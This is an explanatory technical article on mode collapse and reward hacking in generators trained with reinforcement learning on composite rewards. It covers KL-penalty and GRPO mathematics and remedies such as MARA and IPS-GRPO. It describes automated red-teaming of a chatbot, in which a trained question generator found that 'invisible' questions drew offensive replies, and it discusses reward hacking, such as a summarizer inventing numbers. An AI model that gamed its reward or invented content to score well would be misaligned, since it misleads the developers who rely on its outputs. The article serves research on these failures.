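# Mode collapse and reward hacking in generators trained on multiple reward terms

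## What goes wrong when a generator is trained on several scores at once?

A generator is a model that produces outputs such as text, images, molecules or test questions. Most generators first learn by imitating examples. Developers then often train them further with reinforcement learning. The generator (also called the policy in this setting) produces an output, a program scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This score usually combines several others, because developers want several things at once. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo et al., 2026) describes it as routine to train language models on correctness, output format and length together. Such training can fail in two ways. In mode collapse, the generator comes to produce small variations of one output although other good outputs exist. In reward hacking, the score rises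 while what the developers wanted gets worse.

A well-documented early case comes from DeepMind. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for what would make a chatbot offensive before its users found it. People had mostly done this by hand, writing provocative questions one at a time. Perez and colleagues had a language model write the questions instead. The chatbot was a version of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, with written instructions to be respectful and polite. Gopher also wrote the questions. A smaller model, which the team had trained to recognize offensive remarks in dialogue, estimated the probability that each reply was offensive.

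The team first prompted the untrained generator with the opening of a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. Training it to imitate the questions that had worked raised the rate to 8.7%. The team then switched to reinforcement learning. The reward for a question was −log(1 − p), where p was the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. This reward is about 0.7 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 99%. Text without a question mark received a reward of −3.

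Perez and colleagues expected the generator to settle on one high-scoring question, so they added a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. They weighted the penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α, and tried three values of α. The table shows the success rate and two measures of variety for each value. Self-BLEU measures how many words the questions share, so a higher figure means more repetition. The last column gives the proportion of three-word sequences that were unique.

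| Source of the questions | Offensive replies (%) | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | 3.7 | 42.3 | 70.5 |
| After imitating successful questions | 8.7 | 49.8 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7 | 79.3 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3 | 84.4 | 23.3 |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7 | 48.5 | 69.1 |

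At α = 0.3 the generator succeeded more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A typical one was "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Some no longer made sense, such as "If you can be invisible and be invisible, would you be invincible?" The questions worked because of a real weakness in the chatbot, which responded to talk of invisibility by saying that it would spy on people or get away with things.

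With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied as those of the human adversaries and slightly more effective. Most of the variety disappeared when the penalty was lowered from 0.4 to 0.35, though three settings are too few to locate the drop precisely.

### The composite reward and its parts

The number that such a generator learns to raise is a composite reward, most often a weighted sum:

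$$R = \sum_k w_k R_k$$

Each $R_k$ is a reward term, one of the scores that go into the total, and $w_k$ is its weight. The primary reward stands for the real task. An auxiliary reward covers some side property, such as brevity or style. In the DeepMind experiment the classifier's score was the primary reward, with weight 1 − α, and the drift penalty entered as a negative term with weight α. (Strictly, the team put the penalty into the training loss and not into the reward, but it pulls on the generator in the same way.)

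Almost every reward term is a proxy, a measurable score used in place of what the designers want. The classifier's score was an imperfect proxy for offensiveness, and the rate of offensive replies was itself a proxy for what a safety team needs, a broad catalog of the chatbot's failures.

The penalty compares the generator with a reference model, the model as it was before reward training. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and hence the name KL penalty. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, in which $\pi$ is the generator and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model:

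$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The penalty applies whenever the generator gives an output more probability than the reference model did, and β scales it. If the generator ended up producing only one question, which the reference model would have written once in a thousand tries, the divergence would be log 1000, or about 6.9, and the penalty would be 6.9β.

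Dividing the DeepMind objective by 1 − α shows that its three settings are equivalent to β values of about 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43. Across these settings, the penalty for total collapse in the toy case falls from 4.6 to 3.0, while the reward for a question almost certain to draw an offensive reply is 4.6. The real training was messier, but this arithmetic suggests why reducing the penalty for drifting by about a third could make so much difference. Korbak and Perez (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without any such penalty, reward maximization turns a language model into a degenerate distribution, even when the reward is accurate.

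### One training step

Perez and colleagues used an older algorithm, which trains an additional network to predict the expected reward. Researchers now commonly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO compares outputs with one another instead of using that network.

A step begins with one prompt, for which the generator produces a group of G outputs; Shao and colleagues sampled 64. The scoring program computes the composite reward $R_i$ of each. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives each output an advantage:

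$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in outputs with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap limits how far one update can go, and a KL penalty, whose weight β is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, keeps the generator close to the reference model.

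For example, four answers to a math problem are scored with weight 1 on correctness and 0.5 on format. One is correct and well formatted (1.5), one is correct but badly formatted (1.0), one is wrong but well formatted (0.5), and one is wrong and badly formatted (0). Subtracting the mean (0.75) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.56) gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If all four had been correct, subtracting the mean would have removed the correctness term, and format alone would have determined the update.

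An answer gains probability by outscoring others in its group, however good or bad the whole group is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the spread of rewards within a group inflates the advantages when that spread is small. Some researchers therefore skip the division, although this weakens the signal from hard questions that the generator only occasionally gets right. The weights also don't fully control how much each term contributes to the sum, since a term with high variance can dominate it, as *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on translating music into programs, notes in passing.

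### Mode collapse

In statistics, a mode is a peak of a probability distribution. For a generator, it is a cluster of similar outputs to which the model assigns high probability. Mode collapse occurs when the generator's outputs concentrate on one or a few of these clusters even though other good outputs exist.

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained differently. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into outputs such as images, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell those outputs from real examples. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow et al., 2014), which introduced the method, warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different random inputs to the same output. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) described generators that always emit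 the same point.

The term "mode collapse" was in use by 2016. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed it on a toy problem whose real data formed eight clusters in a ring. The generator in an ordinary GAN settled on one cluster, then moved to another when the discriminator learned to reject the first. This cycle repeated without the generator ever covering all eight. On a harder dataset with 1,000 known modes, an ordinary GAN with a small discriminator produced about 31 of them. According to Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), total collapse is rare in practice, but partial collapse is common. A partially collapsed generator might produce many images with the same colors or textures, or many views of the same dog.

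Mode collapse in reward training differs from mode collapse in GANs in two ways. First, a GAN has a set of real examples to match, so one can count what is missing. A generator trained on rewards usually has no list of all the good outputs, so a claim of collapse rests on a comparison with the reference model, with human work, or with somebody's judgment of what else would have been acceptable. Second, a GAN's discriminator keeps changing during training. Metz and colleagues observe that against a fixed discriminator, the generator's best move is to put everything on the single point the discriminator rates highest. A fixed reward function creates the same incentive throughout training, because it never changes in a way that would move the generator off the peak it has found.

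Metz and colleagues also explain why dropped modes are easy to miss. People who judge sample quality may never notice that a mode is missing, and dropping modes can even make samples look better, because the generator keeps the most typical modes and can devote more capacity to them.

### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward that a policy earns and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for its average true reward, the one the designers care about. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

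$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the score and makes things worse.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If all three rooms matter equally but the proxy omits the bedroom and kitchen, cleaning only the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2). The proxy can also fail when it includes every room but weights them wrongly. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy gives each a weight of 1. Cleaning the attic and bedroom (proxy 2, true value 2.5) then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the kitchen (proxy 1, true value 3). Choosing the weights of a composite reward by feel risks this second kind of error. Slightly wrong weights can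 be harmless, though. If the kitchen were worth 2 instead of 3, the equal-weight proxy would never reverse a true ranking.

The condition is very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including randomized ones, a pair of reward functions escapes it only if one of them is constant. Knowing that a proxy is hackable is therefore little help in predicting whether training will go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) offers a criterion closer to practice. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and it defines reward hacking as occurring when the optimized policy gets less true reward than the base policy did. Anyone with an independent measure of the true reward can check this. The literature also uses "specification gaming", "reward gaming" and "reward overoptimization" for the same thing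 or close relatives of it.

### Each failure without the other

Suppose the prompt asks for a prime number below 100 and the reward is 1 for any prime. A generator that always answers 7 gets a perfect score without reward hacking, because every answer is correct, but it never produces the other 24 primes.

Suppose a generator writes news summaries, and one reward term counts the numbers in each summary as a sign of informativeness. The generator learns to make up numbers. This is reward hacking without mode collapse, because the summaries can still differ as much as the articles do, with different false numbers in each.

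Mode collapse and reward hacking overlap in the "invisible" questions. The reward scored each question without regard to the thousand before it, so repeating a single successful pattern was the easiest way to raise the average. But Perez and colleagues had set out to find diverse failures. The untrained generator's success rate was only 3.7%, but that came to 18,444 questions, which clustered around quite different weak spots, including theft without consequences, embarrassing moments and remarks about bodies. For a team that wants a catalog of failures, those questions are probably more useful than a 42% success rate obtained largely with one trick. By that standard, the reward ranked the two generators in the wrong order, and the collapse was itself reward hacking. The same run was a success for a team that only wants to imitate a determined hostile user, who would repeat whatever works.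 Whether collapse counts as hacking therefore depends on whether variety was part of the aim, which a composite reward often leaves unstated.

### Two simple measures of variety

Self-BLEU comes from Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), who proposed it in *Texygen* as a gauge of mode collapse in text. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a sentence's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference sentences. Zhu and colleagues take each generated text in turn, use all the others as its references, and average:

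$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}\big(y_i,\ \{y_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

Perez and colleagues compared each question with 1,000 others and kept the highest match. Because these details vary between papers, their figure of 84.4 can be compared only with the other figures in their table.

The alternative is to compare meanings. An embedding model turns each output into a vector $e_i$, placing similar contents close together, and the measure is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

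$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here a higher value means more variety. Unlike word overlap, the formula also works for images and molecules, given a suitable embedding model.

Self-BLEU and embedding-based diversity scores can disagree. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. The first set describes somewhat different situations, including a walk without the dog, while the second restates nearly the same walk in shuffled word order. Self-BLEU, reversed so that higher means more diverse, rates the second set as more diverse, 0.593 to 0.486. An embedding-based score that roughly counts distinct items rates the first set higher, 2.7 to 1.9 out of a possible 4.

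In a wider test of 12 measures, Zhang and colleagues found that word-based measures gave high scores even to sentences with randomly scrambled words, while embedding-based measures agreed better with GPT-4o's ratings of diversity. GPT-4o matched human judges about 81% of the time, so its ratings contain some error. Researchers still often report both kinds of measure, as *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) and *Structure Liberates* (2026) do.

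Perez and colleagues checked their result with three further measures, and all of them ranked the methods in the same order. But all four measures are based on words, which was enough to detect a generator that kept using the word "invisible". They would have scored a generator as far more varied if it kept asking what someone would do if nobody could see them, but used different words each time.

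## Why does maximizing reward narrow the output even when the reward is accurate?

Repeating one top-scoring output earns the highest possible average reward no matter how accurate the score is, so a better classifier would not have fixed the repetition in DeepMind's red-teaming run. A KL penalty counteracts this narrowing, and an exact formula gives the variety that remains when the reward and the penalty balance.

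### The distribution that training aims for

Take a single prompt, and assume that the generator can represent any distribution over outputs. With the KL penalty written out, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The last denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z, fixes that:

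$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Substituting this back gives $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the generator π. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. It is the reference model with each output's probability reweighted exponentially by its reward.

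Several groups had derived this before. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used it to ask whether a generator would be diverse if training worked perfectly. They compared two outputs, which makes Z cancel:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

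The table applies this to two outputs whose rewards differ by 0.1. It gives the odds of the better output against the worse one, first when the reference model produces both equally often and then when it produces the better one 100 times less often.

| β | Equally common at the start | Better output 100 times rarer at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1 to 37 |
| 0.04 | 12 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
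| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 220 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 2.7 × 10⁴¹ to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting. At that value the second output has disappeared for all practical purposes, although it scored only 0.1 lower. (The 0.04 row is the setting in *DeepSeekMath*.)

In the right-hand column, the more likely output changes at β = 0.1/ln 100, or about 0.022. Between roughly 0.014 and 0.043, both outputs remain in play because neither is more than ten times as likely as the other. That range applies only to this pair, and a third output with a different reward would need a different range. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the switching rule in a small simulation with two peaks worth 0.75 and 1.0. Under the rule, the switch should occur at β ≈ 0.132, and in the trained distribution the more likely peak did change between 0.15 and 0.10.

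If the two rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1 and β drops out. Two correct answers with reference probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 keep their 100 to 1 ratio for every β. Equal rewards are normal in math training, where each correct answer earns 1 and each wrong answer earns 0. Weakening the penalty removes more of the wrong answers, but it doesn't make the rare correct answer more likely relative to the common one. Calling this collapse is a little harsh, since the reference model already had the imbalance before training.

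Some researchers blame the form of the penalty instead. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the usual "reverse" form, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is often said to favor single modes. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls this choice a neglected key to the loss of diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues are skeptical. They show that the optimum for the "forward" form, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-R(y))$, where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two outputs with equal rewards therefore again keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model.

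The form of the penalty matters a good deal when rewards are unequal. With only two outputs, equally common at the start and 0.1 apart in reward, the forward form favors the better one by about 2.4 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 20 to 1 at β = 0.01. The reverse form favors it by 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. Changing the divergence can therefore greatly reduce the effect of small reward differences, but it can't make a rare answer more likely relative to an equally good common one.

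### A small term can decide between good outputs

A question might have 1,000 correct answers, all equally likely at the start and all earning 1 for correctness. One of them also earns a style bonus of 0.1. The correctness term is the same for every answer, so it cancels out of the ratio of any two answers' probabilities. At β = 0.1, the answer with the bonus ends up with about 0.3% of the probability, which is harmless, but at β = 0.01 it gets 96%.

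Once many outputs earn the full correctness reward, the effect of another term with a weight of 0.1 depends on how large 0.1 is relative to β, even if it seems small next to the weight of 1 for correctness. A length penalty of 0.001 per token would have the same effect, because the rewards of two correct answers would differ by 0.1 if one were 100 tokens longer.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) calls this the tie-breaker effect and treats it as a useful tool. If a reward measures only correctness, a rambling correct answer scores the same as a concise one, and a small length penalty is enough to favor the concise one. A small format bonus works the same way. But the same mathematics applies to preferences no one intended. If a learned style scorer gives slightly higher marks to answers with a certain opening phrase, and β is small enough, nearly all the correct answers will open with that phrase.

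GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can make a small reward term count for even more. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct and four earn a style bonus. Those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001. GRPO does not divide the KL penalty this way, so on that step a bonus of 0.001 counteracts the penalty as strongly as a bonus of 0.1 would.

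### How the frequent outcome pulls ahead

The formula for π* describes where training would end, given enough time and a penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the path that training takes when there is no penalty. They reduced the generator to a choice among a fixed list of outcomes. Outcome i has reward $r_i$, probability $p_i$, and a logit $z_i$, the adjustable number from which a softmax function computes the probability. Following the gradient of the average reward gives

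$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=p_i\,a_i,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the outcome's advantage, its reward minus the current average. The factor $p_i$ appears because training can reinforce an outcome only when the generator produces it.

An outcome's current probability can outweigh its quality for a long time, because its update is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a decent outcome with reward 0.9 has probability 0.6, the best outcome, with reward 1, has probability 0.01, and all other outcomes have reward 0. The average reward is 0.55. The decent outcome's update is 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21, and the best outcome's is 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045, so the decent outcome pulls ahead at first even though the best one has the larger advantage.

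Sinha and colleagues illustrated the effect with a grid in which two end points earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. An agent trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but eventually nearly all its attempts went to the end point with 35 paths, despite a bonus for randomness. In text, an answer that can be phrased in many ways would have a similar advantage.

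If all rewards are equal, every advantage in Sinha and colleagues' equation is zero, so the expected update is also zero, however unequal the probabilities are. They therefore claim more than the equation supports when they say that collapse is inevitable, even with equal rewards, and that probability ratios diverge exponentially.

The more interesting case has two best outcomes, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and reward 1, above a worse outcome with probability q and reward 0. The average reward is 1 − q, so the two good outcomes each have an advantage of q. Putting this into the equations gives

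$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}=q\,(p_1-p_2),\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=-q^2\left[(1-q)^2+p_1^2+p_2^2\right]$$

The more frequent outcome becomes relatively more likely, but the advantage driving this shrinks as the worse outcome disappears. Once q is small, the bracket lies between 1.5 and 2, and q falls roughly as 1/t. The log-ratio then grows no faster than about ½ log t, so the odds grow no faster than the square root of time.

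Suppose the two good outcomes have probabilities of 60% and 40% when errors are already rare. By the time they reach 75% and 25%, the error rate has fallen by another factor of about 26, which takes about 26 times as long. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, reduces this to about 5 times as long, but the error rate still has to fall by the same factor. With endless training, one outcome's probability would approach 100%, but a finite run may stop long before that.

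Even when rewards differ, the odds between outcomes grow more slowly than exponentially. With only two outcomes whose rewards are Δ apart, the log-ratio of their probabilities changes at a rate of $2\Delta p_1p_2$. As the worse outcome becomes rare, the odds against it grow in proportion to time. The output still collapses onto the better outcome, which is justified if the difference in reward matters to anyone.

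Adding a KL or entropy penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum, π*, has fixed odds between any two outputs. If two outputs have equal rewards, the penalty pulls their odds back toward the reference ratio. With a small β, π* may be extremely narrow. Sinha and colleagues also argue that these penalties merely delay collapse, but this narrowness is a property of the optimum, not a sign that the penalty is wearing off.

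### Sampling noise and limited capacity

Those equations describe average updates, but real training uses small random groups of samples. Even if two correct answers are equally likely, a group of eight could contain five copies of the first, two of the second and one wrong answer. Every correct copy gets the same positive advantage, so the first answer is reinforced five times and the second twice. The first is then more likely to outnumber the second in the next group.

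*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) tested this in a toy problem with three correct tokens. GRPO quickly concentrated on one token when that token started with a lead. It also collapsed onto one token in all five runs where the three started equal, though more slowly. Which token it collapsed onto was arbitrary. It was the same token in three of those runs and each of the other two tokens in one run.

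This drift also requires rewards to differ within the group. If all eight answers are correct and correctness is the only term, the advantages are zero and the generator doesn't change. With a composite reward, differences in length or style can keep the rewards unequal even after every answer is correct, so random leads can keep growing.

GX-Chen and colleagues saw collapse in a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B, when they prompted it for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave both answers a reward of 1. Over a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the model had favored before training. The formula for π* explains a lasting preference for 1 but not the runs that settled on 2, which look more like the random drift in the toy problem.

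Limited capacity may add to the problem. The formula assumes that the generator can represent any distribution, which a real network cannot do. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that are 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. The ideal generator would keep the reference model's full range of valid outputs and drop everything else. A network may be unable to do that without also producing some invalid outputs, and repeating a few outputs that are certainly valid is much easier to learn. As β falls, the reward lost to invalid outputs grows relative to the penalty, and training moves toward the narrow solution. This qualitative prediction from the paper would explain why a generator can end up far less varied than π*, even with equal rewards.

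### Why nonzero probability is not the same as variety

Some papers state flatly that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one model to write subtly wrong steps in math solutions and another to catch them, and included both terms in each model's objective. They prove in an appendix that the optimum gives every output a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and conclude that the generator cannot collapse onto a few outputs.

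The proof is correct, but its conclusion is about a different property. If two outputs have equal reference probabilities and their rewards differ by 0.1, a penalty weight of β = 0.001 gives the worse one a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the generator will almost certainly never produce it in practice. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the highest rewards as the penalty goes to zero.

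A language model computes its next-token probabilities with a softmax, which never gives exactly zero. DeepMind's generator therefore gave every possible question some probability, even though 78% of the questions it produced contained the word "invisible".

A more useful figure is the effective number of outputs, which is the exponential of the distribution's entropy. It equals 1,000 for 1,000 equally likely answers. In the earlier example, where one answer had a style bonus of 0.1 and β was 0.01, it is about 1.6, even though all 1,000 answers still have nonzero probability.

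An entropy bonus helps by weakening the reference model's preferences among answers. If the bonus has weight η, the optimum becomes proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\exp(R(y)/(\beta+\eta))$. With β and η both at 0.05, a 100 to 1 disadvantage in the reference model shrinks to 10 to 1. But the bonus also encourages variety among wrong answers, which usually far outnumber the right ones. Suppose ten correct answers have reward 1 and a million wrong ones have reward 0, with an entropy bonus of weight 0.1 and no KL penalty. Each correct answer is then 22,000 times as likely as each wrong one, but the generator is correct only 18% of the time. In the toy problem in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, the entropy bonus likewise increased variety only by shifting probability to incorrect tokens.

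### Raising the reward of rare good outputs

If the objective itself has a narrow optimum, one remedy is to choose an objective with a broad one. GX-Chen and colleagues start from a threshold τ, above which an output counts as good. In each batch they choose an anchor z, the good output with the highest reference probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), then replaces the reward of every good output y with

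$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

and leaves the other rewards alone. With reference probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 and β = 0.01, the rare answer gets a bonus of 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.046. Substituting the new reward into the formula for π* shows why the amount is right. The reference probability of y cancels, and every good output ends up as likely as the anchor. The method needs no measure of how outputs differ from one another.

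On the task with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give both answers about equally often and still got the format right. Results for chat were more mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a learned reward model and tested it on creative prompts. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a related algorithm that scores each output against the others in its group.

| Method | Training reward | Reward from a different model | Distinct kinds of answer | Diversity of meaning |
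|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward version produced more distinct kinds of answer, with a standard error of about 0.26, and scored better with a reward model not used in training. Neither version recovered the diversity of meaning the model had before training.

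In molecule design, MARA modestly increased the number of different high-scoring molecules found by REINVENT, an established generator. On the SYNTH task, it raised the average from 6,569 to 6,834 at a reward threshold of 0.80. But a coarser count, of structurally different groups, fell from 67 to 59, so the extra molecules did not increase structural variety.

The threshold helps with composite rewards because every output above it gets the anchor's reward, regardless of small differences in style. But the anchor's reward also ignores real differences in quality among these outputs, and an output that passes the threshold by exploiting a flaw in the scorer gets a larger bonus the less plausible it was to begin with.

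Rarity is also a crude measure of originality in text. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so added length alone makes an answer rarer. A hundred extra tokens with an average log-probability of ln ½ would add 0.69 to the reward at β = 0.01 without making the answer more original. MARA also treats two wordings of the same idea as separate outputs.

### Dividing reward by frequency

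Sinha and colleagues propose to cancel the factor $p_i$ in the update by dividing each reward by the outcome's probability. They estimate that probability from the group itself. In their version of GRPO, called IPS-GRPO (for inverse probability scaling), the reward becomes

$$\tilde r(o)=\frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat p(o),\,\epsilon)}$$

where $\hat p(o)$ is the share of the group that reached outcome o, and ε stops very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards.

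Suppose six outputs in a group of eight give answer A and two give answer B, and both answers are correct and worth 1. Ordinary GRPO gives every output an advantage of zero, which leaves the imbalance unchanged. Inverse scaling divides each reward by the answer's share of the group, so each A gets 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each B gets 1/0.25 = 4. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.15, so each A has an advantage of −0.58 and each B has +1.73. The update makes B more likely and A less likely, although A is also correct.

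Under the average updates, training now settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, since

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k$$

is zero exactly there. Equally good outcomes end up equally likely, regardless of where they started.

IPS-GRPO found far more valid solutions than GRPO on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many. The puzzles ask for every causal diagram that fits the data, every stack of blocks that fits a view from above, or every logical rule that fits a set of observations. A computer can list all the valid solutions, so the share that a model finds can be measured exactly. With Gemma-3 4B, GRPO found 16% of the causal diagrams, 32% of the block stacks and 10% of the logical rules, while IPS-GRPO found 44%, 90% and 61%.

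The gains depend on the settings. On the causal puzzles, a group of 4 found only 18%, a group of 16 with ε = 0.2 found 44%, and a group of 32 with the same ε found 26%. The test set has only 50 causal puzzles, so the irregular pattern may be partly noise.

The molecule results are harder to interpret. Both teams used REINVENT as their baseline and took their two reward functions from the same earlier work. The score combines how strongly a molecule binds with whether chemists could make it, and ALL-AMIDE restricts which chemical reactions are allowed. The table shows how many different molecules passed each threshold.

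| Task and threshold | REINVENT, run by GX-Chen and colleagues | MARA | REINVENT, run by Sinha and colleagues | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 418 | 1,580 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 1 | 1,478 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 0 | 20 |

IPS-GRPO beats the baseline, REINVENT, in every row, but REINVENT performs far worse here than in the other paper. On ALL-AMIDE, Sinha and colleagues allowed only 5,000 reward evaluations, and GX-Chen and colleagues must have used more, since their REINVENT runs found over 5,400 molecules. The smaller budget can't fully explain the gap, because REINVENT needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find its first 100 molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' runs, but did not find 100 in 5,000 evaluations in Sinha and colleagues' runs. The clearest evidence for inverse scaling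 therefore comes from the puzzles.

Counting frequencies also requires outcomes that repeat, such as diagrams or final numerical answers. Two essays or images will almost never be identical, so each would have a frequency of one in eight and the scaling would have no effect.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks pursue the same target by another route. They train a generator so that the probability of an output is its reward divided by the sum of all rewards. A widely used training loss measures the deviation from this rule directly:

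$$\left(\log Z+\log\pi(y)-\log R(y)\right)^2$$

Here Z is the sum of all rewards, which the network has to learn during training. An output with a reward of 1.0 is then only 1.11 times as likely as one with a reward of 0.9, whereas at the KL-penalized optimum with β = 0.01 it was 22,000 times as likely.

In practice, Z is hard to learn when the possible outputs are all the texts of a given length. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) report in *Stable-GFlowNet* that poor estimates of Z make training unstable and can themselves cause mode collapse. They instead compare outputs in pairs, so that Z cancels. In red-teaming tests, this produced several times as many distinct successful prompts as the ordinary method. FlowRL, which trains language models to match a reward distribution, did no better overall than plain GRPO in the HypoSpace tests, so evidently training does not always reach a diverse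 target.

Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, extend inverse scaling to outputs that never repeat exactly. The method divides each output's reward by a measure of how crowded the neighborhood of its embedding $e_i$ is:

$$\tilde R_i=\frac{R_i}{\rho_i},\qquad \rho_i=\sum_{j=1}^{G}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|e_i-e_j\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The width h determines how close two outputs must be to count as neighbors. Suppose six images in a group of eight are nearly identical, and the other two are close to each other but far from the six. The density is then about 6 for each of the six images and about 2 for each of the other two. The scaled rewards have the same proportions as in the example with A and B.

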